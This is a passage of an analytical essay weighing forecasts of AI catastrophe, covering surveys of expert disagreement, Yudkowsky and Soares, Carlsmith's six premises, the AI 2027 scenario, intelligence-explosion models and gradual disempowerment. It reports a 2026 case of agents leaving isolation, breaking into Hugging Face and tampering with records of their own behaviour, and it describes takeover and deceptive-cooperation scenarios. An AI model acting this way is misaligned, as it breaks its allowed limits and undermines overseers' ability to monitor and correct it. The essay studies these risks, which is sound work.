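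Timing matters much more to a sceptic who expects serious harm but places it after 2100. The median sceptic put the chance of one of the wider set of harms between 2100 and 2200 at 12%. If that risk was spread evenly over the century and everything happened fifty years earlier than they assumed, about six percentage points would move into this century. Their forecast for the wider harms before 2100 would then rise from 7.6% to nearly 14%. Since the groups differed so much about speed, the superforecasters' record of expecting slow AI progress is a real reason for them to raise their estimates.

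But the concerned participants need more than a good record of predicting capability to justify their 20% estimate. They also have to be right that advanced systems will tend to have dangerous goals and that people won't contain them in time. Someone could have predicted every test score since 2022 without knowing anything about either. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence because they show how AI systems and the companies responsible behave when something goes wrong, though so far only on a small scale.

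### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak and colleagues used a much larger set of arguments, though the speakers weren't trying to reach agreement. They had language models extract each guest's claims about the effects of AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The models then broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including premises the speaker seemed to assume but didn't state. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work and produced the final version. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them.

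The models sorted the premises into five kinds: present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs by the same speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. The models then looked for the "root" disagreements in these pairs, those that would remain even if the speakers settled every other point.

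| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. About two-thirds of the root disagreements were over causes or forecasts, far more than we would expect from how often speakers relied on such premises. Speakers talked most about present facts but disagreed about them much less often.

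One pair is the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who is optimistic, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who is not. LeCun argued that people will have AI assistants that filter out manipulation by other AI systems, and that breakthroughs will spread through the industry too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy argued that keeping a superintelligent system safe forever would be like writing the most complex program in history without a single bug and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. Both considered extinction unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and whether other AI systems could make a failure recoverable.

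LeCun's premises are only partly about AI. Markets and habits, as well as software, affect how quickly rival companies copy a breakthrough and whether ordinary people will use protective assistants. "Causes and forecasts" therefore covers both the technology and society's response to it, and the percentages don't separate the two. Still, judging by the percentages, more facts about today's AI systems would probably resolve only a minority of these disputes.

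Koçak and colleagues think their results agree with the institute's, since both studies found that people disagree mostly about what will happen and why, not about what would be good. That seems right but incomplete. A method based on transcripts could miss values that speakers never mention, but this one found proportionally more disagreement over values when guests discussed whether AI companions can replace human relationships. There were too few arguments to be sure of the difference, however. The five categories also do not include the disagreement that Rosenberg and colleagues found most fundamental, which is about how far to trust a long theoretical argument. The models would miss that disagreement and count only the disagreements about causes and forecasts that come with it.

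The figures also cover only guests the host thought would be interesting company for several hours, and many of them build AI or write about it. A guest who made several arguments about extinction counts many times, because each argument is paired with every argument on the other side. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this repetition when they calculated their margins of error, and the pattern held. They acknowledge that their method doesn't test whether an argument is any good.

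### Using the probabilities in policy

If careful people still differ by a factor of more than a hundred after two months of discussion, it is unclear how a government should use their estimates. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued against basing policy on such estimates because they rest on judgement alone. Superforecasters have shown good judgement on ordinary political questions, but nobody has shown that this skill extends to rare disasters.

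Such skill would be very hard to show. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of many independent disasters whose real chance is one in a million. Even if the 1% figure were right, there would be a 37% chance that none of the first 100 happened, so their absence wouldn't expose the error. That chance falls below 5% only after about 300. Someone could therefore exaggerate small risks ten-thousandfold for an entire career without anyone being able to prove it from the results.

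One reply is that governments can't avoid making a judgement by refusing to state a number, because whether they restrict AI companies or leave them alone, they are acting on a view about whether the risk is large enough to justify interfering. Scott Alexander has also defended numerical estimates, arguing that a number is a clear way of saying how likely someone thinks something is, and that people without a formal model can still forecast well. He is right that "20%" is more useful than "a serious possibility". But putting a number on a judgement doesn't test it, and officials may give the number more authority than it deserves because it looks like a measurement.

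Another reply is that many decisions don't depend on who is right. One of the institute's sceptics thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance. Suppose a policy would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and count only the roughly eight billion people now alive. At the concerned median of 20%, the policy would save 160 million lives on average. At the sceptical median of 0.12%, it would still save 960,000. Either figure would justify safety testing or better security at AI companies, provided these measures reduced the risk by that much.

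The argument is weaker at 0.0001%, the lowest of the sceptics' final forecasts. The same policy would then save 800 lives on average, and a government could probably save more by spending the money on roads or hospitals. Very expensive policies, such as stopping the development of AI for decades, could look essential at 20% and hard to defend at 0.12%, especially if they also delayed medical advances. Those decisions depend heavily on the disputed number, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is most persuasive there. They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, which many people who disagree with them also support.

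## Forecasts of sudden AI catastrophe

If knowledge of AI alone is ever enough to forecast the fate of civilisation, it should be enough in the case of a sudden catastrophe, because society would have little time to respond.

### Knowing the end but not the path

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. They reason that developers adjust billions of numbers until a system behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into it, and that many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. They compare this with evolution, which favoured people who liked energy-rich food. People later invented sweeteners without calories.

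They therefore expect a superintelligence to have goals its developers never intended. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials and with no one able to interfere, so the system would take what people need to live, even if it didn't hate them. They expect people to try to stop it and fail.

| Premise | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| Developers can build a superintelligence | AI |
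| Present training methods won't give it the goals they intend | AI |
| Almost any other goals would lead it to take what people live on | AI, and general reasoning about goals |
| Nobody could stop it | AI and the rest of society |

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional forecast. It leaves out the most political premise, that someone will build superintelligent AI, which depends on companies and governments. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban, so they evidently think people could still choose not to build it.

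They don't claim to know the date. On the book's website, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they distinguish easy predictions from hard ones and count the timing as hard. When the physicist Leo Szilard helped warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first would be ready in six years. Wilbur Wright once thought powered flight was a thousand years away. The New York Times suggested it would take at least a million years, about two months before he and his brother flew.

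These examples support only part of the argument. Szilard was right that a bomb was possible, but its effect on civilisation was a separate question. The scientists who thought a nuclear arms race would probably end in war have so far been wrong.

A forecast of sudden AI catastrophe, like any coarse forecast, needs a reason to expect most paths to lead to the same outcome. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has a 1/2⁶⁰ chance of lasting an hour, or about one in a billion billion, even though we can't say when it will decay. We can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat an ordinary player without being able to predict its moves. Some cellular automata allow coarse predictions for a similar reason. In each case we have grounds for expecting the outcome, such as a measured decay rate or a long record of games.

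Critics say nobody has given such grounds for AI. Chess has two players with opposing goals and rules that define winning. An AI system might have no goals that conflict with human survival, several systems might oppose one another, and a system might "win" by getting most of the resources without killing anyone.

Critics also argue that someone who really knows how a process will end usually knows something about its intermediate stages. An astronomer who knows that an asteroid will hit the Earth can say where it will be next month. A theory that AI will lead to extinction should likewise predict something about the systems that come first. One reply is that Leonardo da Vinci could infer from birds that human flight was possible without foreseeing any of the intermediate designs. But this was again an inference about what people could build, and it gave him no knowledge of what aeroplanes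 would do to the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that survival, rather than extinction, needs a special explanation. A world with thriving people is one of a vast number of ways to arrange matter, and a superintelligence would steer towards it only if its goals happened to include it. On this view, most paths lead to extinction because most goals a superintelligence could have would lead to it.

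Counting the goals an AI could have doesn't show how likely each one is. The argument would be convincing if training picked goals at random, but developers train these systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful, which must make some goals far more likely than others.

Present systems provide some evidence for both sides. They mostly do what people ask, which we would not expect if their goals were chosen at random. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation on a security test, coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own behaviour. This fits the claim that systems will acquire access and avoid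 interference in pursuit of almost any task, but it is much weaker evidence that a more capable system would try to take control of the whole planet.

### The fate of other species

The closest thing to data is the record of people displacing other animals. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, as people spread around the world, roughly two-thirds of the genera of large mammals disappeared, as did the Neanderthals and other kinds of human. A changing climate probably contributed, but hunting and burning were major causes in many places. People helped wipe out these animals without needing to hate them, which is close to the mechanism Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

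Since 1500, however, less than 2% of mammal species have been recorded as going extinct, even though people have become far more numerous and powerful. The survivors include animals people find useful, such as cattle, animals they chose to protect, such as whales, and animals they have failed to get rid of, such as rats. A forecaster can therefore get almost any extinction rate from this history by choosing which animals to count.

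The comparison also leaves out one reason to expect less danger from AI and one reason to expect more. Mammoths could not influence what people wanted, whereas developers choose how to train an AI system and can test it before they release it. But people need a living planet, which limits how much of it they can destroy without harming themselves, and a machine might not need one.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization* to readers who object that one machine could hardly defeat a civilisation. They say companies can copy a trained system onto as many computers as they have, and estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025. They also expect a superintelligence to use human factories, robots and DNA laboratories until it could build its own. The point about copying comes from knowledge of AI, but whether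 the system could take over factories and laboratories depends partly on how well people guard them, whether anyone notices, and who can cut off the power.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) splits a similar argument into six premises and gives each a probability, conditional on the earlier premises being true. It covers the period up to 2070 and considers systems that can plan, understand their own situation and outperform the best people at important tasks.

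| Premise | Probability | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | AI |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | Markets and governments |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | AI |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | AI, and decisions about its use |
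| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | AI and society's response |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Values |

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Raising every figure by ten percentage points, with a limit of 100%, gives 13%, and lowering every figure by ten gives 2%. Few people could say whether their confidence in such a premise was 40% or 50%, so the result is only a rough indication. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%.

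Knowledge of AI could do more to rule out Carlsmith's catastrophe than to establish it. An expert who knew everything about AI could settle the first and third premises. If either were false, this route to catastrophe would be mostly ruled out. If both were true, the other four would still leave the risk at about 20%, and shifting those four probabilities by up to ten percentage points each gives a range of 10% to 34%. News about capability alone also has a limited effect on the estimate. Someone who is now 95% sure of the first premise, and accepts Carlsmith's other probabilities, gets a risk of 7.5%.

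Yudkowsky has long objected to estimates made this way, and calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each stage and multiplied these to get about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

Splitting a claim into stages can lower its estimated probability for several reasons. People hesitate to give any stage a probability near 100%, and the effect grows when the stages are multiplied. Six stages at 90% give 53%, but six at 75% give 18%. The stages may also be linked, as in the sceptics' lists of what would have to go wrong. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, and so more likely to survive the next. The list may also leave out other ways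 to reach the same outcome. Carlsmith's, for instance, doesn't cover a catastrophe that people cause deliberately with AI.

Carlsmith made each probability conditional on the earlier ones, which deals with part of the objection if he imagined those conditions vividly enough. Estimating the overall probability from a single story has its own bias, because a smooth story makes it hard to see where it could fail, and people often rate a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts. A forecaster can estimate the overall probability both directly and in stages, and then try to explain any difference.

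### "AI 2027" and its dates

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems are superintelligent by the end of 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a good forecasting record. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his 2021 blog post predicting the years up to 2026 could pass for a slightly garbled history of that period.

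The scenario's dated predictions let anyone check it. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, did so early in 2026.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of fixing software, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Yearly revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion | June | October |
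| Its lead over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group averaged by category because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally gives 75%. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can do was slightly ahead of the group's model but at only 66% of the pace on its published graph, which contained an error.

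The group's forecasts have since moved in both directions. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns* reported that by the end of 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to around 2030. In April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed little but admitted a serious weakness in their method. They had been extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete, and it was unclear what length, if any, would mean that AI could replace a company's programmers.

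The latest revision is much larger. METR, the testing organisation, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, calculate that AI itself accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times, which puts this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They now think AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at a little under 50%.

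The 65% and the five months measure different things. The 65% is an average across test scores, revenue and computing power for the industry in 2025, and the five months relates to the speed of research at one company in late 2026. Still, the forecast dates have moved a long way, given that this is the subject the forecasters know best.

A single wrong input can cause errors of this size. According to a review by Scott Alexander, quoted in a LessWrong comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, an influential earlier model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of computing. But it used a rate of 30% a year for improvement in algorithms, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms would improve fourfold at the first rate and 240-fold at the second.

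Another reader noted that we can grade claims about test scores and revenue, but can't grade the claim that a system is aligned until something goes wrong. The scenario's two endings make this problem worse. In late 2027 a small committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to slow down after finding signs that the company's best system is misaligned. In one ending they press on and AI has killed nearly everyone by 2030, while in the other they slow down and humanity survives. Both endings share every earlier prediction, so even if all of those came true, we would have no reason to think one ending more likely than the other. Which ending happens depends on the committee's decision, which nobody could predict by studying an AI system.

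The story's first two years were closer to events than most forecasts, so the psychologist Gary Marcus was too harsh on them when he called the story "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". His criticism is fairer about the ending, which is supported only by the authors' reasoning.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

The scenario depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research, the research produces better systems, and years of progress take months. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) argues that this is very unlikely. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but disputes the assumption that they would then improve this quickly.

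Thorstad's first objection is that such fast growth would be extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model that fitted past population growth but implied that the human population, now about eight billion, would be infinite by 2026.

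Thorstad also cites the decline in research productivity that Bloom and his colleagues measured, and gives drugs as another example. In America, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but to less than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Replacing human researchers with AIs wouldn't bring those fish back, so he expects AIs to face the same decline.

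Bottlenecks are another problem. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole process gets only ten times faster. Thorstad adds that computing hardware faces physical limits, and that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources that go into it.

Chan and colleagues take the possibility far more seriously. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They accept that ideas become harder to find, and include this in their model. If A is the quality of AI software and E is the research effort going into it, then

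dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find and λ measures how much extra effort helps. The number of human researchers grows slowly. But if AI systems did all the research, better software would supply more or better researchers, and E would grow in proportion to A. It is as if every fish caught brought another fisherman to the pond. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

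A^(λ−β)

so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

Using estimates from three areas of AI research, Chan and colleagues take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01. With these values, each doubling of quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress after about 17 months is ten times faster than today.

If λ is instead 0.81, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last, and a thousandfold improvement would take about seven and a half years rather than 18 months. For two of the three areas, the 90% range of estimates includes a ratio of λ to β that low. The true ratio could also be lower than estimated, because computing power grew quickly over the same period and may have produced some of the gains credited to better software. Limited evidence also suggests that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest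 training runs. However, the true ratio could be higher than estimated, because most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a system's initial training.

Chan and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, which seems right. But Thorstad's very low confidence is harder to defend now than it was in 2022. Anthropic reports that AI systems completed 26% of its research work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Whether the remaining work will slow progress is mostly a question about AI and computing, which our imaginary expert could answer. The expert would then know how capable the systems would become, but not yet how they would affect the rest of the world.

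### How large a lead would be enough?

Knowledge of AI would be enough to forecast the risk if one system, or whoever controlled it, were so far ahead that nobody else could change the outcome. Chan and colleagues warn that the usual checks among states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others".

Chess ratings show how a lead can have this effect. A player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score

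1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

of the points on average. Between equals, improving by 100 rating points raises the expected score from 50% to 64%. For someone 1,200 points behind, the same improvement raises it from 0.1% to less than 0.2%. A forecaster can ignore how well the weaker player slept or prepared.

But the formula assumes equal armies. If a beginner has a queen and two rooks and Stockfish has only a king, the beginner should win. People would start with nearly all the world's factories, power stations and weapons, and nobody knows how much more intelligent an AI would have to be to overcome that advantage. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and what developers and governments can control, and point out that neither has an agreed measure. They add that the gap can widen without control failing if the safeguards were stronger than necessary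 to begin with.

The lead also has to be over other AI systems. If the best companies are within two months of each other, rivals could check whoever is ahead, though if progress were ten times faster than today, a two-month lead would equal 20 months of progress at the current pace. Rivals might also catch up by theft, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training an AI system able to replace human researchers, and perhaps the system itself. Whether anyone gets far enough ahead could therefore depend on security at a few companies.

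A smaller lead might be enough where attack is easier than defence. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. In other areas, the experiments, materials and supply chains that new technologies need would slow an attacker too.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), co-written by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues against the view that everything depends on whether developers align the first superintelligence, partly because technology would speed up while people and institutions would not. For example, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the speed. Robert Kennedy, who took part in it, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

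A catastrophe that unfolds within hours makes existing arrangements more important to the forecast, even though it might seem to make society less important. People would have no time to set up a new regulator or agree a treaty, so they would have to use whatever is already there. A forecaster would therefore need to know who can shut down a data centre, whether outsiders inspect the leading companies, and how carefully laboratories check orders for DNA.

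Society's choices also determine whether anyone gains such a lead. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a ban, and Lifland and colleagues for a pause, because they think people could still prevent it. If someone did gain an overwhelming lead, the result would depend on who was in control. If an AI system was acting on its own, the forecast might be possible, because complete knowledge of AI would include the system's goals. If the system obeyed its owners, the forecaster would also have to know what they wanted.

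## Forecasts of slow decline under AI

A slow decline would give governments, companies and voters years to respond, so anyone who forecasts one also has to forecast their responses. Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses about AI catastrophe, the sudden "decisive" one and the slow "accumulative" one, differ in how the damage starts and spreads.

### How small harms could add up

On the decisive route, a single system that can reach almost everything causes trouble that grows unchecked, because each resource the system acquires helps it acquire more. On the accumulative route, ordinary AI systems in many places each disrupt only some parts of society. These disruptions make one another worse where they meet, until some trigger causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

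Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a hypothetical scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a universal basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what to believe, and badly secured household devices give attackers a way to reach power grids. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot, the false stories already circulating make it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

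How far small harms accumulate depends on how fast society repairs them. Suppose AI adds 4 points of damage a year, and society repairs 20% of the existing damage each year. The damage settles at 4/0.2 = 20 points. If society repairs only 5% a year, it settles at 80. If collapse comes at 100 points, society survives a sudden shock of 50 points in the first case but not in the second. The rate of repair depends on engineers, courts, public finances and trust. Kasirzadeh expects AI to weaken society's ability to correct itself, though AI might also strengthen it, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do.

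One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the same connections helped scientists develop and distribute vaccines, and the world economy was larger in 2021 than in 2019. So the pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly in an interconnected world, but not that such a world would fail to recover.

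Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides a similar route into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, the harms will be much worse together than separately, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. He deliberately leaves out the ways AI could help defenders, and compares this with NASA engineers who study how a mission could fail without predicting that it will. This is a sensible way to prepare for trouble, but it can't produce a probability, which would have to take those benefits into account. His model also depends on assumptions, for example that no single actor comes to dominate the world and that change stays slow enough for people to keep up.

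### Modelling several technologies together

*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, a paper from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, quantifies this kind of collapse. It projects 19 indicators, including GDP and trade, from 2025 to 2075 under five scenarios: climate disaster, world war, runaway AI, an escaped product of synthetic biology, and a long technological boom that ends in collapse. In these projections, the world recovers within 25 years from even a very severe catastrophe if it happens alone. If several catastrophes happen close together around the middle of the period, there may be no visible recovery within 25 years. If they also make one another somewhat worse, three to five catastrophes are enough to put humanity on a path towards extinction.

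Including other technologies makes this a better test of the accumulative hypothesis than a model of AI alone, but the results depend heavily on assumptions. In the model, a "high" shock changes an indicator's annual growth rate by 50%, which usually means slower growth rather than decline. An economy that grows by 3% a year is 4.4 times as large after fifty years. If its growth rate halves, it still doubles, and if the rate halves three times, to 0.375%, it still grows by about a fifth. Such slowdowns could never lead to extinction, so the steep declines must come from further assumptions about when growth turns negative and how much catastrophes worsen one another.

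There is hardly any historical data for estimating that second effect. Five catastrophes make ten pairs, most of which no modern society has experienced, let alone all five together. The model also tracks economic decline, not deaths, and the paper describes its projections as uncertain. The paper gives a reason to study how dangers interact, but little evidence about how likely a fatal combination is.

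### Losing control without a collapse

People could also lose control while everything seemed to be going well. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described this in *What failure looks like* (2019), before either Kasirzadeh or Bales. He argued that machine learning is best at goals people can easily measure. For instance, a police force can use it to reduce reported crimes, which isn't the same as preventing crime. In his scenario, people at first notice such gaps and correct the measure. As the systems become more complicated, people need AI to make the corrections too, and it again pursues something easy to measure. Eventually companies profit by manipulating customers, and laws only seem to solve problems.

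Christiano thought there might never be a clear point at which everyone agreed things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while. He called this going out with a whimper. He also described a faster ending, in which some AI systems seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while that is useful to them. During a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, many of these systems could stop cooperating at once. This second ending resembles Kasirzadeh's trigger, except that the systems that caused the collapse would still exist afterwards and people might be unable to get rid of them.

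The slow part might not last long. In the comments under the essay, Christiano wrote that it "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker, because he expected AI progress to be very fast by then. Carl Shulman, another researcher, argued that such an in-between state would be unstable and would lead to one of two more definite outcomes. People who had fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo the manipulation. If they had already lost the ability to do that, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

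### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument that doesn't require any AI system to disobey or seek power. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people at least some of what they want, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike. But Kulveit and colleagues think a more important reason is that these institutions can't work without people. They argue that we easily overlook this because we have never seen an institution that could.

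Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Companies make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money, which most of them earn by working. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to do the rest. If AI could do the rest as well, most income would go to whoever owned or controlled the AI. Companies would have reason to replace workers with AI because they can copy a trained system cheaply, and because governments tax and regulate employees far more than AI. Workers and employers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would make the workers easier to replace.

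Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this dependence pushed states to educate their citizens and give them political rights. States funded mainly by oil need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. Even a dictator needs police officers who are willing to obey. If machines did the policing, a government could ignore protests that would once have brought it down.

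Cultures depend on people too, because an idea that ruins everyone who believes it tends to disappear along with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems could also create and spread ideas. Kulveit and colleagues give the harmless example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in a Microsoft chatbot in 2023. Users published their conversations with Sydney, developers trained later models on text that included them, and a few lines of instructions can now make other companies' models behave much like Sydney.

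These changes could reinforce one another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People could then afford to live, but they would depend for their income on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy, and absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't meet their basic needs. Only absolute disempowerment would clearly threaten human survival, but the researchers would also count relative disempowerment as an enormous loss.

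### What the forecast assumes

| Premise | What a forecaster would need to know about |
|---|---|
| AI and robots can do nearly all work better or more cheaply than people | AI, robotics and the cost of energy |
| Companies and states that keep people in charge lose to those that don't | AI, markets and competition between states |
| Institutions serve people largely because they need them | Taxation, armies and political history |
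| Votes, laws and property won't protect people nobody needs | Elections, courts and ownership |
| People won't reverse the process while they still can | Politics |

Knowledge of AI could nearly settle the first of these premises and help with the second, but the others are about society. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which turns the scenario into a flowchart, similarly concludes that much of the work of prevention would consist of managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

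The history of oil gives mixed support to the idea that governments neglect people they don't need. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since discovering a large field in 1969, but it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world, probably because its institutions were already strong. Pensioners also count against the idea. Most do no paid work, but they vote, and rich countries spend a great deal on them. It may matter, though, that they live among workers who expect to retire one day. Nobody knows how a democracy would treat its citizens if hardly any of them worked.

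Property might not protect people reliably either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But this took generations, and most aristocrats did not end up destitute.

### Do incentives fix the outcome?

A forecast that depends on how so many institutions behave can't predict much about the course of events, but it could still get the outcome right if competition pushed most paths towards the same end. Companies have wanted profits for centuries, and states have wanted to keep up with their rivals for just as long. Christiano thought countries that slowed AI down would quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

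How far behind cautious countries would fall depends on how much AI speeds up growth. If a cautious country's economy grows by 2% a year and its rival's by 5%, after twenty years the rival's economy will have grown by a factor of about 1.8 relative to the cautious country's. Many countries have lived safely beside neighbours with a larger economic advantage than that. If the rival grows by 20% a year, the factor is about 26, and staying cautious looks much more dangerous. Someone who knew all about AI could say a good deal about which case is more realistic, but growth also depends on how quickly companies reorganise and whether governments let them.

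Countries have sometimes restrained profitable practices without losing to their competitors. In 1833 Britain banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, and it remained the world's leading industrial power for decades. Competition can also help people. According to Tilly, states educated their citizens partly to compete. Competition could therefore lead a state to invest in its citizens or to neglect them, depending on how useful they were. This makes the first of the table's five premises, about what AI can do, more important than the list suggests, but the other four don't follow from it.

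### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. He argues that people in their accounts mostly look on. People have often fought back against new machines. English textile workers smashed them in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI.

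Jedlička also doubts that there would be a single worldwide decline, since the United States, China and the European Union have very different laws and welfare systems. He thinks people's expectations could change the outcome too. If enough people believed that overwhelmingly powerful AI was coming, they might disrupt or stop its development, an upheaval he calls a "social singularity".

Jedlička is right that people would react, and this is a strong reason to distrust any detailed account of a smooth decline. His examples give less reason to expect them to succeed. The machine-breakers lost, and he acknowledges that such movements often had little lasting direct effect. The screenwriters did better because the studios still needed scripts, but workers whom AI had already replaced would have no labor to withhold. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while companies and armies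 still depend on people, but fewer people have a reason to resist then. Jedlička also accepts that an uprising could fail and leave those in power stronger than before. His argument adds possible futures without showing how likely each one is.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection. It argues that Kulveit and colleagues' case depends on institutions today serving people well enough for mistakes to get corrected, and that if this is wrong, their proposed remedies should be reconsidered. The post also describes a 2026 paper in which Subramanyam Sahoo extends their argument. Sahoo argues that because people are less efficient than AI, they delegate more to it, lose the skills they no longer use, and find it ever harder to resist. This mechanism is plausible, but someone would still have to measure how quickly officials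 lose skills when they delegate.

### Signs to watch

A slow decline would leave evidence as it happened. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of income, the money AI systems spend without supervision, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Governments' dependence on wage taxes would be another useful sign.

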